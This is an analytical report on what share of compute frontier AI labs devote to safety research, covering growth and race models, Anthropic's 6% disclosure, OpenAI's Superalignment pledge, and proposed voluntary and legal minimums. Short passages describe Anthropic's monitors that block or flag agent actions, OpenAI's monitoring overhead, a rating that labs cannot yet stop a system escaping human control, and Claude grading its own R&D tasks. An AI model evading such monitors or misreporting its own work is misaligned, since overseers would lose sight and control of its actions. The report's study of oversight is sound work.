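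The growth models also give some reason not to slow down. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stagnation isn't safe once a dangerous technology exists. Faster progress can bring protective technology sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Gan's state hazard includes part of this effect, since a slower lab spends longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's main case, the benefit of extra time for safety learning outweighs the harm from extra exposure.

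### Spending schedules for donors

A charitable funder has to choose between spending now and investing the money to spend more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder who controls all the money donors have set aside for AI risk. The funder can pay for safety research or for influence over how AI develops, and both become less effective per dollar as yearly spending rises. The chance that AGI goes well depends on how much research and influence have built up by the time it arrives.

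They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. If the problem is moderately difficult, their best guess is that funders should spend about 30% a year until 2030 if the median arrival date is 2030, 12% if it is 2040 and 10% if it is 2050.

A harder problem can justify either faster or slower spending, depending on when AGI is likely to arrive. In the model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, later ones achieve much more, and then the returns fall. If AGI is likely by 2030, a hard problem justifies spending faster, at about 35% a year, to reach the steep part of the curve in time. If AGI is likely to take until 2040 or later, a hard problem justifies saving, because the funder can reach the steep part later with more money.

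A higher discount rate, for example because another catastrophe might come first, also favours spending sooner. More surprisingly, a "fire alarm" does too. This is a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives that lets the funder spend quickly at the end.

The best schedule usually improved the chance of success by a modest 5–15%, in relative terms, compared with spending only the returns on the capital. Cook and Corlouer warn that the model poorly handles research that others pay for. The gain also depends on what happens to savings. Their best guess was that savings would grow by 20% a year at first, but FTX, whose foundation they named as an important funder, went bankrupt the following month.

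A lab has a stronger reason than a donor to spend early, because it can't save this month's computing time for next year. It can, however, expect to have more chips by then.

### When several labs race

Gan's allocation model has one lab that follows whatever rule a regulator sets. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), replaces that lab with three that compete for a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

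Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds but gains the full advantage of arriving sooner. Labs acting together would accept another month of delay if it lowered cumulative hazard by 0.0025, while racing labs would each require a reduction of about 0.083. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. Gan sets the strength of that contest to make racing labs choose the 50% research share, so the comparison shows how strong the incentive to race would have to be to produce that share, not how strong it actually is.

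If a regulator made all three labs give 25% of their compute to safety, and they kept capability research at 50%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 46%. But the added safety makes racing more worthwhile, so the labs would raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Their response would cancel about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

This probably overstates the problem, because labs in the model get nothing from serving customers and in this case leave them no compute, whereas a real lab needs the revenue. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and it means that a minimum safety share works better alongside some limit on capability research.

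One careful lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone. If one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. The same cut by all three labs would lower the risk to 6%, but the takeoff period would last 69 months. If the delay can be at most 12 months, the best common limit on research leaves a 47% risk, not much better than the 51% from early safety spending that causes no delay.

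Gan also finds that labs would slow down on their own if they all published their capability findings at once, since none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

### When safety research might not work

A regulator has to choose a rule before knowing how productive safety research is. Gan tests this with 13 versions of the safety technology. In ten of them, safety work doesn't advance capability, and a constant share chosen in advance leaves the risk within 0.3 percentage points of what it would be under the best constant share for that version.

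That means only that the regulator couldn't have chosen a much better share; the risk can still be high. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the risk is 98% at full speed and 97% under the rule with the 11.5% service limit.

In the remaining versions, safety work speeds up capability research, with each unit of safety compute adding up to a fifth of a unit of research compute. The chosen rule can then leave the risk up to 5.9 points higher than necessary at the same service limit. Most of this excess is a missed opportunity, because safety work that also improves the product takes less away from customers, and a regulator who knew about the effect could have required more of it.

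Low productivity is a bigger problem for a regulator who wants to promise a particular level of safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a cap of about 1.6% a month on the hazard from each of three companies, and the 12-month limit on delay. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the cap, so safety knowledge has to halve it almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, this would take at least 17 of the 30 available months at the assumed productivity. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the cap and the delay limit.

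If productivity is at least 69%, one plan that works is to spend a year with all the lab's compute on safety. The lab's compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original research programme with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and keep the rest on safety. Even at 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and no commercial lab would survive that without outside money.

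For a 12-month pause with most compute on safety, Gan finds that starting immediately is best or very close to it, unless better models make safety research three times as productive and half of what the lab learns early stops applying to later models. If both are true, the pause should start in month 9, which leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%.

If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that holds capability research at 7.7% of compute and safety at 25% would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower progress would keep the lab working with each dangerous model for longer. A one-year pause at the start would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, because the lab would have more chips when it resumed and would pass through the most dangerous stages faster. That benefit could disappear if rapid progress is more dangerous than modeled.

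## What frontier labs spend on safety now

Gan's calculations start from a lab that gives 5% of its compute to safety, and Anthropic's share seems close to that. Its disclosures and accounts imply that about 4% of its total compute, or $1.8 billion a year, goes to safety. That estimate combines data from three periods and could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Public data doesn't support even this rough an estimate for the other frontier labs.

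### What Anthropic counted

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published the estimate that safety accounted for 6% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, along with two other measures of AI development. Days earlier, its chief executive had called on labs to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic chose to report compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

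Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate. IT之家 reports that it excludes the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers and any work that improves both capability and safety. Leaving out work that serves both purposes could change the estimate a lot, as it did with the invented lab's instruction-following work.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures, though this doesn't affect the 6% figure. EconoTimes takes it as the share of R&D compute that goes to AI-driven research. IT之家 takes it as safety's share of that AI-driven research, which would mean that safety makes up more of AI-driven research than of other research. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. A company would need to know how much compute AI-driven research uses to set such a limit, so the EconoTimes reading seems a bit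 more likely.

One week of data gives a rough idea of safety's share of R&D compute but can't show whether the week was typical. Suppose a lab normally uses 100 units of R&D compute a week, including 6 for safety. If a big training run adds 50 units of capability research, safety's share falls to 4%, although the safety teams have as many chips as before. If a run has just ended and 40 of the usual 100 units sit idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises to 10%. A second sample from another stage of the training cycle would help more than a more precise figure for July.

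Anthropic describes the measures as prototypes and says it expects the numbers would change if labs coordinated on pacing. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

### From 6% of research to $1.8 billion a year

Turning the 6% into money takes three steps:

1. Epoch AI's Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year.
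2. In the first half of 2026, as Gan works out from Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.
3. If R&D made up 73% of compute, safety's 6% of it comes to 4.4% of all compute, or about $1.8 billion a year.

The 73% includes free users and internal use, which aren't necessarily R&D, and this would make the estimate too high. But the 73% is also a minimum, so the true R&D share could be higher. The figure also changes quickly, as the equivalent minimum for 2025 was 62%. Gan cites a separate estimate that put Anthropic's R&D share that year at about 60%.

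The periods don't match either. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so it spent more in the third quarter than in the previous two combined. Some of the third-quarter spending was for short-term compute, which Anthropic may not keep renting. But You finds that its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate $40 billion would soon be too low.

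| Assumption | Safety's share of all compute | Safety compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4.4% | $1.8 billion |
| R&D is 60% of compute | 3.6% | $1.4 billion |
| Spending stays at its rate in the first half of 2026 | 4.4% | $0.8 billion |
| Safety classifiers use a further 4% of all compute | 8.4% | $3.4 billion |

The 4% for classifiers comes from Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, so it only illustrates how much the omission could matter. Their example also gives 64% of compute to capability research and 4% to other research, which makes other research 5.9% of R&D compute. That is almost the same as Anthropic's figure, but it doesn't support that figure because the example is invented.

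The 6% also measures the compute Anthropic used rather than the money it spent. Its spending includes idle chips (7% of the total in Dean and Larsen's example) and infrastructure other than chips. If safety teams mostly use older, cheaper chips, their share of the bill could be smaller than their share of computing power.

The $1.8 billion a year is about $440 million a quarter, or 2.6% of the $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly, but this duty doesn't specify how much it must spend on safety. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

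### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Gan cites estimates that R&D took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. These estimates distinguish R&D from serving customers, but not safety research from capability research. If half of the $50 billion goes to R&D, each percentage point of that R&D spending devoted to safety is $250 million a year, and the difference between a 1% share and a 6% share is $1.25 billion. OpenAI once promised compute to its Superalignment team, but the promise doesn't show how much the team used, so it can't establish which share is closer to the actual one.

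For the other labs, even total compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Data-centre power that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | One large Amazon campus and an OpenAI memo |
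| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Two data centres in Memphis, plus smaller sites |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4–5 million | Google's statement that its cloud business gets about half |
| Meta's AI lab | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Outside estimates of how much goes to ranking posts and ads |

None of these estimates separates out safety spending. Even if Google DeepMind disclosed the percentage of its R&D compute that went to safety, outsiders would struggle to convert it to dollars because they don't know how much the company spends on R&D compute in total. xAI agreed to rent one of its two large data centres and part of the other to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, so some of the chips xAI owns should now be counted in Anthropic's total.

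Epoch AI's comparison leaves out Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so for them it doesn't provide a denominator either.

Comparing two labs that did publish a share would also take care, because one may count the compute cloud partners use to sell its models and the other may not. Epoch AI thinks that including Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25%, and by 50% at most. Increases of that size would lower a 4% safety share to 3.2% or 2.7%. Epoch AI notes in its documentation that the developer may not be able to move those chips to research, so there is a good case for leaving them out when the question is how a lab divides the compute it controls.

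### Staff and monitoring

Anthropic says hundreds of its people work on safeguards against dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. At $1 million a year each, as at the invented lab, 300 people would add $300 million to the $1.8 billion of compute, and 900 would add $900 million. "Hundreds" is too vague to calculate their share of headcount, and the people who build safeguards may not be the ones who do safety research.

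Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude also graded the tasks, so the exact figure may be unreliable. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If agents take over safety research in the same way, a lab could do much more of it without hiring anyone, and the extra spending would go to compute.

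Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows how little staff time some safety work needs. One system checks what agents are about to do and can stop them. In August it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about 1 in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to a person. Even if each of those took a full working day to read, ten people could read them all. Switching off both systems would hardly change a lab's safety headcount, but the lab would lose most of its ability to see what its agents were doing.

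### Grades instead of budgets

The best-known comparison of labs' safety efforts is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

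The grades don't measure spending. The reviewers relied mostly on published policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, with a survey to fill gaps. These sources can show what a lab has promised and published, but a grade such as C+ can't be converted into a share of compute. The grades also came out two months before Anthropic published its 6% figure.

A lab could spend heavily on safety and still get a poor grade. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Keeping such a commitment on paper costs almost nothing until a model reaches the threshold. In the weakest category, existential safety, the reviewers credited the companies for their research but judged it inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control. That judgement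 is mostly about what the research has achieved, and more money might not have changed it.

The failing grades are harder to interpret. None of the three companies that failed had answered the survey (nor had Alibaba), so the reviewers had less information about them. Mistral objects that the approach penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers choose and build their own safety controls. If Mistral is right, its customers pay for part of the work that makes its models safer, and neither a grade nor a lab's compute disclosure would capture that spending.

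### Governments and donors

Public bodies and donors have much smaller budgets. The British government started the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American equivalent in fiscal year 2024. The estimated cost of Anthropic's safety compute for one year is more than ten times those two budgets combined, though the budgets are a few years old.

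The donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have directed roughly $336 million to AI safety since 2011. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn does most of his giving, distributed about $34 million in 2025, not all of it for AI. At the rate estimated above, Anthropic uses $34 million of safety compute in a week.

A week of Anthropic's safety research isn't necessarily worth as much as the fund's whole year. $34 million would pay 170 researchers $200,000 each for a year, and they could criticise the labs freely and work on questions that a lab has no commercial reason to ask. But they mostly couldn't buy access to the strongest unreleased models, so some safety research would remain out of reach however much donors gave.

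### Where a ratio of 100 to 1 comes from

People often repeat that the world spends 100 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. Ratios like this depend on what is counted on each side:

| What is compared | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's other R&D compute and its safety compute | 16 to 1 |
| All of Anthropic's other compute and its safety compute | 22 to 1 |
| Anthropic's revenue and its safety compute | 38 to 1 |
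| World capital spending on AI and Anthropic's safety compute | about 570 to 1 |
| World capital spending on AI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants | about 29,000 to 1 |

The last two rows use Epoch AI's figure of nearly $1 trillion a year for AI capital spending in 2026. This figure is a poor measure of capability research because it covers data centres that will run for years, many of which will be used to recommend videos or serve customers instead of training frontier models. One lab's safety compute or one fund's grants are an equally poor measure of the world's safety work.

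If Anthropic's safety compute is the only safety spending counted, AI spending has to be about $175 billion a year for the ratio to be 100 to 1. Anthropic and OpenAI together spend roughly half that on compute, so adding the AI spending of Google and Meta could bring the ratio to 100 to 1. But that calculation would leave out the safety spending of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which in effect counts it as zero. If each of them spent as much on safety as Anthropic seems to, the ratio would be about 25 to 1.

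## Public calls and voluntary pledges for a fixed share

Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute is far below the shares researchers have called for and one lab has promised. OpenAI pledged 20% of some of its compute in July 2023. In October 2023, a group of prominent scientists asked for at least a third of AI R&D budgets, and in November 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed 25%. None of these numbers is based on an estimate of how much risk the spending would remove.

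### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made its pledge when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team was small, but the work needed a lot of chips because OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

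Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But it was unclear what the 20% was a share of, because "secured to date" could mean only the chips OpenAI was using in July 2023 or could also include chips it had ordered for later. The South China Morning Post applied the four years to securing the compute instead of using it, and wrote of compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years".

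One source said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, *Fortune*).

These readings differ widely because a fixed amount of compute becomes a small share of a fast-growing total. Suppose OpenAI's compute triples each year, about as fast as its compute spending was due to grow in 2026. A fifth of its July 2023 capacity would be 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two, 0.7% after three and 0.25% after four. The table gives the average share over each period.

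| Reading of the pledge | First year | Fourth year | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, including new chips | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of July 2023 capacity, every year | 11% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 5% of July 2023 capacity, every year | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% of July 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Safety gets 73 times as much compute under the first reading as under either of the last two. If OpenAI had already ordered enough chips to triple its capacity and meant to count them, the figures in the last three rows would be up to three times as high.

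### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

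Five of the sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problems had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s requests for comment.

In a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it got 1–2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. If those chips were half as fast as average and the 1–2% counts chip-hours, the team had about 0.5–1% of OpenAI's computing power. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

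Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications. But Leike made the complaint under his own name, and the accounts agree that the team got far less than it expected. Over the team's first year, 1–2% of total compute is less than the first three readings in the table require, and it fits only the last, in which nearly all the compute comes at the end.

OpenAI gave a different account in a 2024 letter to US senators. It said that the pledge was for compute over several years and had always covered safety work across the company, and that OpenAI was still upholding it. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because it promised the compute to a research problem and said OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". But that problem was aligning superintelligent AI, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current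 models safer. If ordinary product safety counts towards the 20%, the pledge is much easier to keep.

On OpenAI's reading, nobody can call the pledge broken until July 2027, and OpenAI may well keep it. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the promised compute was potentially worth more than $1 billion. Spread evenly over four years, $1 billion is $250 million a year, or 0.5% of the $50 billion OpenAI's president said it would spend on compute in 2026. A lab could spend that much on safety across the whole company and still give its main long-term alignment team too few chips.

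The company also got much of the benefit of its promise up front. Leike told the *New Yorker* that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who stayed because of it had no way to claim the chips later.

### A third of R&D, or half

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* the following May, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate, according to Insurance Journal.

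The work they want funded includes alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also includes reducing bias, representing the values of the many groups AI will affect, and defending society against AI-enabled cyberattacks and influence operations. Some of this would fall outside the safety compute that Anthropic counted, so the third and the 6% don't cover quite the same work.

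The authors gave several reasons for a large increase:

- Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.
- Bigger models would not solve these problems by themselves, so they needed dedicated research.
- Researchers had done comparatively little work on many of them, so more effort might bring progress.
- Being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early.

These are good reasons to spend more than 1–3%, but they support a fifth or a half just as well as a third. Bengio and colleagues describe the third as comparable to spending on capabilities. But if the other two thirds all go to capability research, capabilities get twice as much as safety. The two are equal only if another third goes to something else, such as applying existing models to medicine.

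Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, reports that Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio of safety to capability spending as high as one to one. An equal split is easy to remember and signals that safety matters as much as capability, but equally important goals can need very different budgets. Moving a dollar from capability research to safety is worthwhile only if it does more good there, and that could stop being true well before safety receives half the budget, or only after.

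The race model by Jensen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how dangerous AI would have to be for labs to choose such shares themselves. Suppose there are two identical labs, and a disaster means each lab loses the prize plus an equal further amount. The labs put a third of their compute into safety if each has about an 8% chance of causing a disaster, and half if that chance is about 17%. Society would want more safety at the same level of risk.

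A third would be more than five times Anthropic's present share. The table applies different shares to Anthropic's R&D compute, which is roughly $29 billion a year if R&D takes 73% of its $40 billion compute spending, as estimated earlier. The last column uses Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, and treats all other R&D as capability research.

| Safety's share of R&D compute | Safety compute per year | Slowdown in capability research |
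|---|---|---|
| 6% (July 2026) | $1.8 billion | – |
| 20% | $5.8 billion | 8% |
| 25% | $7.3 billion | 11% |
| 33% | $9.7 billion | 16% |
| 50% | $14.6 billion | 27% |

A lab that moved to a one-third share on its own would fall roughly two months behind its rivals in the first year. That is a serious disadvantage in a close race, so a lab might make such a pledge only if others did too. But if the lab's compute grows fourfold a year, capability research would be back to its old amount of compute within three months.

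### 25% when models reach a set score

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a share that depends on how capable models are. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The strongest public model at the time of the attack that ptd uses as a starting point, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. Labs would commit to 25% by the time models reach 205, and to more after that.

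The 25% comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often makes up at least 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and 25% is the midpoint. The 205 comes from comparing disasters:

1. The worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, caused about $700 billion of damage.
2. The most damaging AI attack so far, by ptd's reckoning, was a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost about $3–6 billion.
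3. Chernobyl was therefore about 117 to 233 times as costly, which is between 6.9 and 7.9 doublings.
4. If danger doubles with every five ECI points, AI reaches the Chernobyl level 34 to 39 points above 169, at 203 to 208.

The assumption that danger doubles every five ECI points comes from an older relationship between ECI and the length of software tasks that AI can complete. An AI that can complete tasks twice as long can't necessarily do twice the damage, and ptd calls this inference heavily simplified and inaccurate. The trigger would be about 238 to 248 if danger doubled every ten points, and about 190 to 193 if it doubled every three. The starting point also rests on a single event, so one much larger attack would lower the trigger.

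The nuclear comparison shows that an industry can spend a quarter of its construction costs on safety and still build plants, but not that 25% is right for AI. Regulators require reactors to withstand particular accidents, and the cost of doing so determines the share. A reactor that cooled itself without pumps might be safer, with a smaller share of its cost going to safety. Nuclear safety money also goes to things engineers know how to build, such as containment structures and backup cooling, whereas much of a lab's safety compute goes to research that may fail. A share of a one-off construction cost is also a poor guide to how a lab should divide its chips every month.

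The proposal also leaves open which compute the 25% applies to. If R&D is 73% of a lab's compute, 25% of all compute is 34% of R&D compute, about the share Bengio and colleagues asked for. If the 25% applies only to R&D compute, it is 18% of all compute.

Linking the share to capability is more promising than the number itself. Bengio and colleagues also wanted policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. But a trigger at 205 would come late, since the post cites a forecast that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything at about 210. Safety work does the most good early in Gan's takeoff period, so a trigger near the end would miss most of that benefit.

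It could also come late because labs have stronger models than the public can test. A lab could pass 205 with an internal model months before it released a model with that score, so the commitment would have to cover internal models too.

ptd concedes that 25% is "obviously, not enough" and contrasts it with plans to slow AI that would hold research to less than a fifth of compute. The hope is that a modest commitment would set a precedent for stricter ones. That is a reasonable political argument, and it depends on whether labs would accept the number and keep to it, much more than on the cost of reactors.

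### Commitments that aren't shares

Some companies pledge a fixed amount instead of a share. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that in October 2026 Nvidia committed $250 million of compute to British AI safety research over five years, through its cloud partners, but adds that "nothing is agreed yet". The pledge comes to $50 million a year, or about ten days of Anthropic's estimated safety compute. It could still matter a lot to academics who can't otherwise afford large experiments.

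A lab can also commit to a safeguard and spend whatever it requires. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI described new monitoring for its riskiest work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. If the covered work normally uses a tenth of a lab's compute, monitoring it takes about 2% of the lab's total compute, including the monitoring itself. That share rises to about 17% if the monitoring covers everything.

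OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (a form of trial-and-error training) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Neither decision would count toward a safety share, even if the delay cost the company more than the monitoring did.

### Whether to fix a number at all

The economic objection to a fixed share is that it is set without regard to how much risk the money removes. A third of the invented lab's R&D compute is $8.3 billion a year. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, $1 billion halves the risk and $2 billion cuts it to a third. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, the best budget for society is $9 billion, close to what the lab would spend. If the chance is 0.1%, the best budget is $2.2 billion, and the lab would waste most of its money. If the chance is 10%, the best budget is $30.6 billion,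 and the lab would spend far too little.

Gan found that a constant share chosen in advance usually does almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge, which partly answers this objection. The finding supports committing before the facts are known, but it doesn't establish how large the share should be, and it holds less well if safety work also speeds up capability research.

That exception could be important. OpenAI planned in 2023 to build an automated researcher, and a system that can do alignment research would probably be good at capability research too. Compute spent on building it could count in full towards a safety pledge while also bringing more dangerous models closer. Dean and Larsen's strict definition of capabilities compute would exclude it, but then some of the most useful alignment work might not count towards the pledge, and labs would have less reason to do it.

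A pledge gives labs a reason to relabel other work as safety, just as a legal minimum would. But if the invented lab pledged a third and counted all its instruction-following work as safety, it would still need another $4.8 billion of safety compute. A higher pledge gives a lab more reason to relabel but is harder to meet by relabelling alone.

Labs may not have enough safety researchers to use a large share well. If the invented lab kept its present 400 safety staff, the pledge would raise its safety compute from $3.75 million per person to about $21 million. The lab would probably spend some of that on oversized experiments that nobody would have run without the pledge. A lab could avoid this by raising the share over a couple of years while it hires people or hands more of the research to AI agents.

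By contrast, one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute held back Superalignment's more ambitious ideas. The team's 25 people could apparently have used more compute than they got, though this doesn't prove that they could have used a fifth of OpenAI's chips productively.

Their experience is also the best argument for a fixed share. Every quarter, the team had to compete for chips with work that brought in revenue sooner. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win those arguments, and the team lost that influence when he fell out with Altman. A share set in advance could protect research whose benefits are distant and go mostly to outsiders, even when its supporters lose power. The share would probably be set at the wrong level, but quarterly bargaining can also get it wrong, and it tends to give safety too little. OpenAI's promise did not offer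 this protection, because the company's leaders could ignore it.

### Writing a pledge that outsiders can check

A better pledge than OpenAI's might commit a lab to spending at least 15% of the R&D compute it uses in each quarter of 2027 on safety projects that meet a published definition. Because the pledge would cover all the R&D compute in use, the share wouldn't shrink as the lab bought more chips. The quarterly minimum would stop the lab from leaving most of the work until the end of the year. If the lab weighted chip-hours by speed, it couldn't meet the target just by giving safety projects its oldest, slowest chips.

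The lab would have to settle the definition before the first quarter and decide whether it covers product safeguards, monitoring and work that also improves capabilities. It should publish its current share under the same definition, because a promise of 15% means little if the lab is already at 14%. Someone who leads safety work should be able to allocate the promised chips without asking the managers who want them for other work.

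Outsiders also need access to the records. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the chip-hours, chip type and purpose of every computing job. They warn that basic logs wouldn't be reliable enough if a lab had a strong incentive to cheat, but estimate that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

Labs have started to bring in outsiders who could do this checking. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its compute allocation, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a first group of outside assessors, from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and OpenAI could extend their work to compute if it made a new pledge. To be useful to the public, outside assessors would need the right to publish the share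 even when the lab had missed its target.

The pledge also needs a rule for missed targets. Suppose a lab falls five percentage points short one year and its total compute triples the next. If it only has to make up the missing chip-hours, it can do so with 1.7% of the second year's compute. That gives it a reason to delay, even though early safety work is often the most valuable. If it has to add the full five points to the second year's share, it must provide three times as much compute as it missed and has much less reason to wait.

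## Fixing the share by law or agreement, and checking it

A lab can drop a voluntary pledge when it becomes inconvenient, so some researchers want governments to set the shares. Two plans from 2026 would do this for compute. No AI law in force sets a minimum share for safety, but the United States and India have tried spending minimums for other companies, some of which responded in ways lawmakers hadn't intended.

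### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" AI, or control how quickly more capable models arrive. About a week later, in August, the AI Futures Project responded with four possible rules.

The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making labs use all their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for training. The project sees this as a stopgap.

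A longer-lasting rule would require labs to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The project assumes the safety work would also advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would. For a lab that previously spent half its compute on capability research, as in Gan's reference case, the effective capability share would fall from 50% to 10%. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, research would slow to about 45% of its former pace. The customer minimum would also stop labs from responding to a safety minimum by racing harder, which Gan found to be a problem with rules that fix only the safety share.

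A 25% share of Anthropic's roughly $40 billion a year in compute spending would be $10 billion, more than five times what it seems to spend on safety compute now. A lab that couldn't use that much could donate compute to outside nonprofits.

If labs published the research, auditors wouldn't have to judge what it was for. But a lab won't want to use its best training methods in an experiment that rivals will read about, so its published safety research may be less relevant to its real models. The project would therefore allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design. It would also start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to tolerate even if labs in effect spent all of it on capability research. The minimum would rise to 25% once the system seemed to be producing useful safety work.

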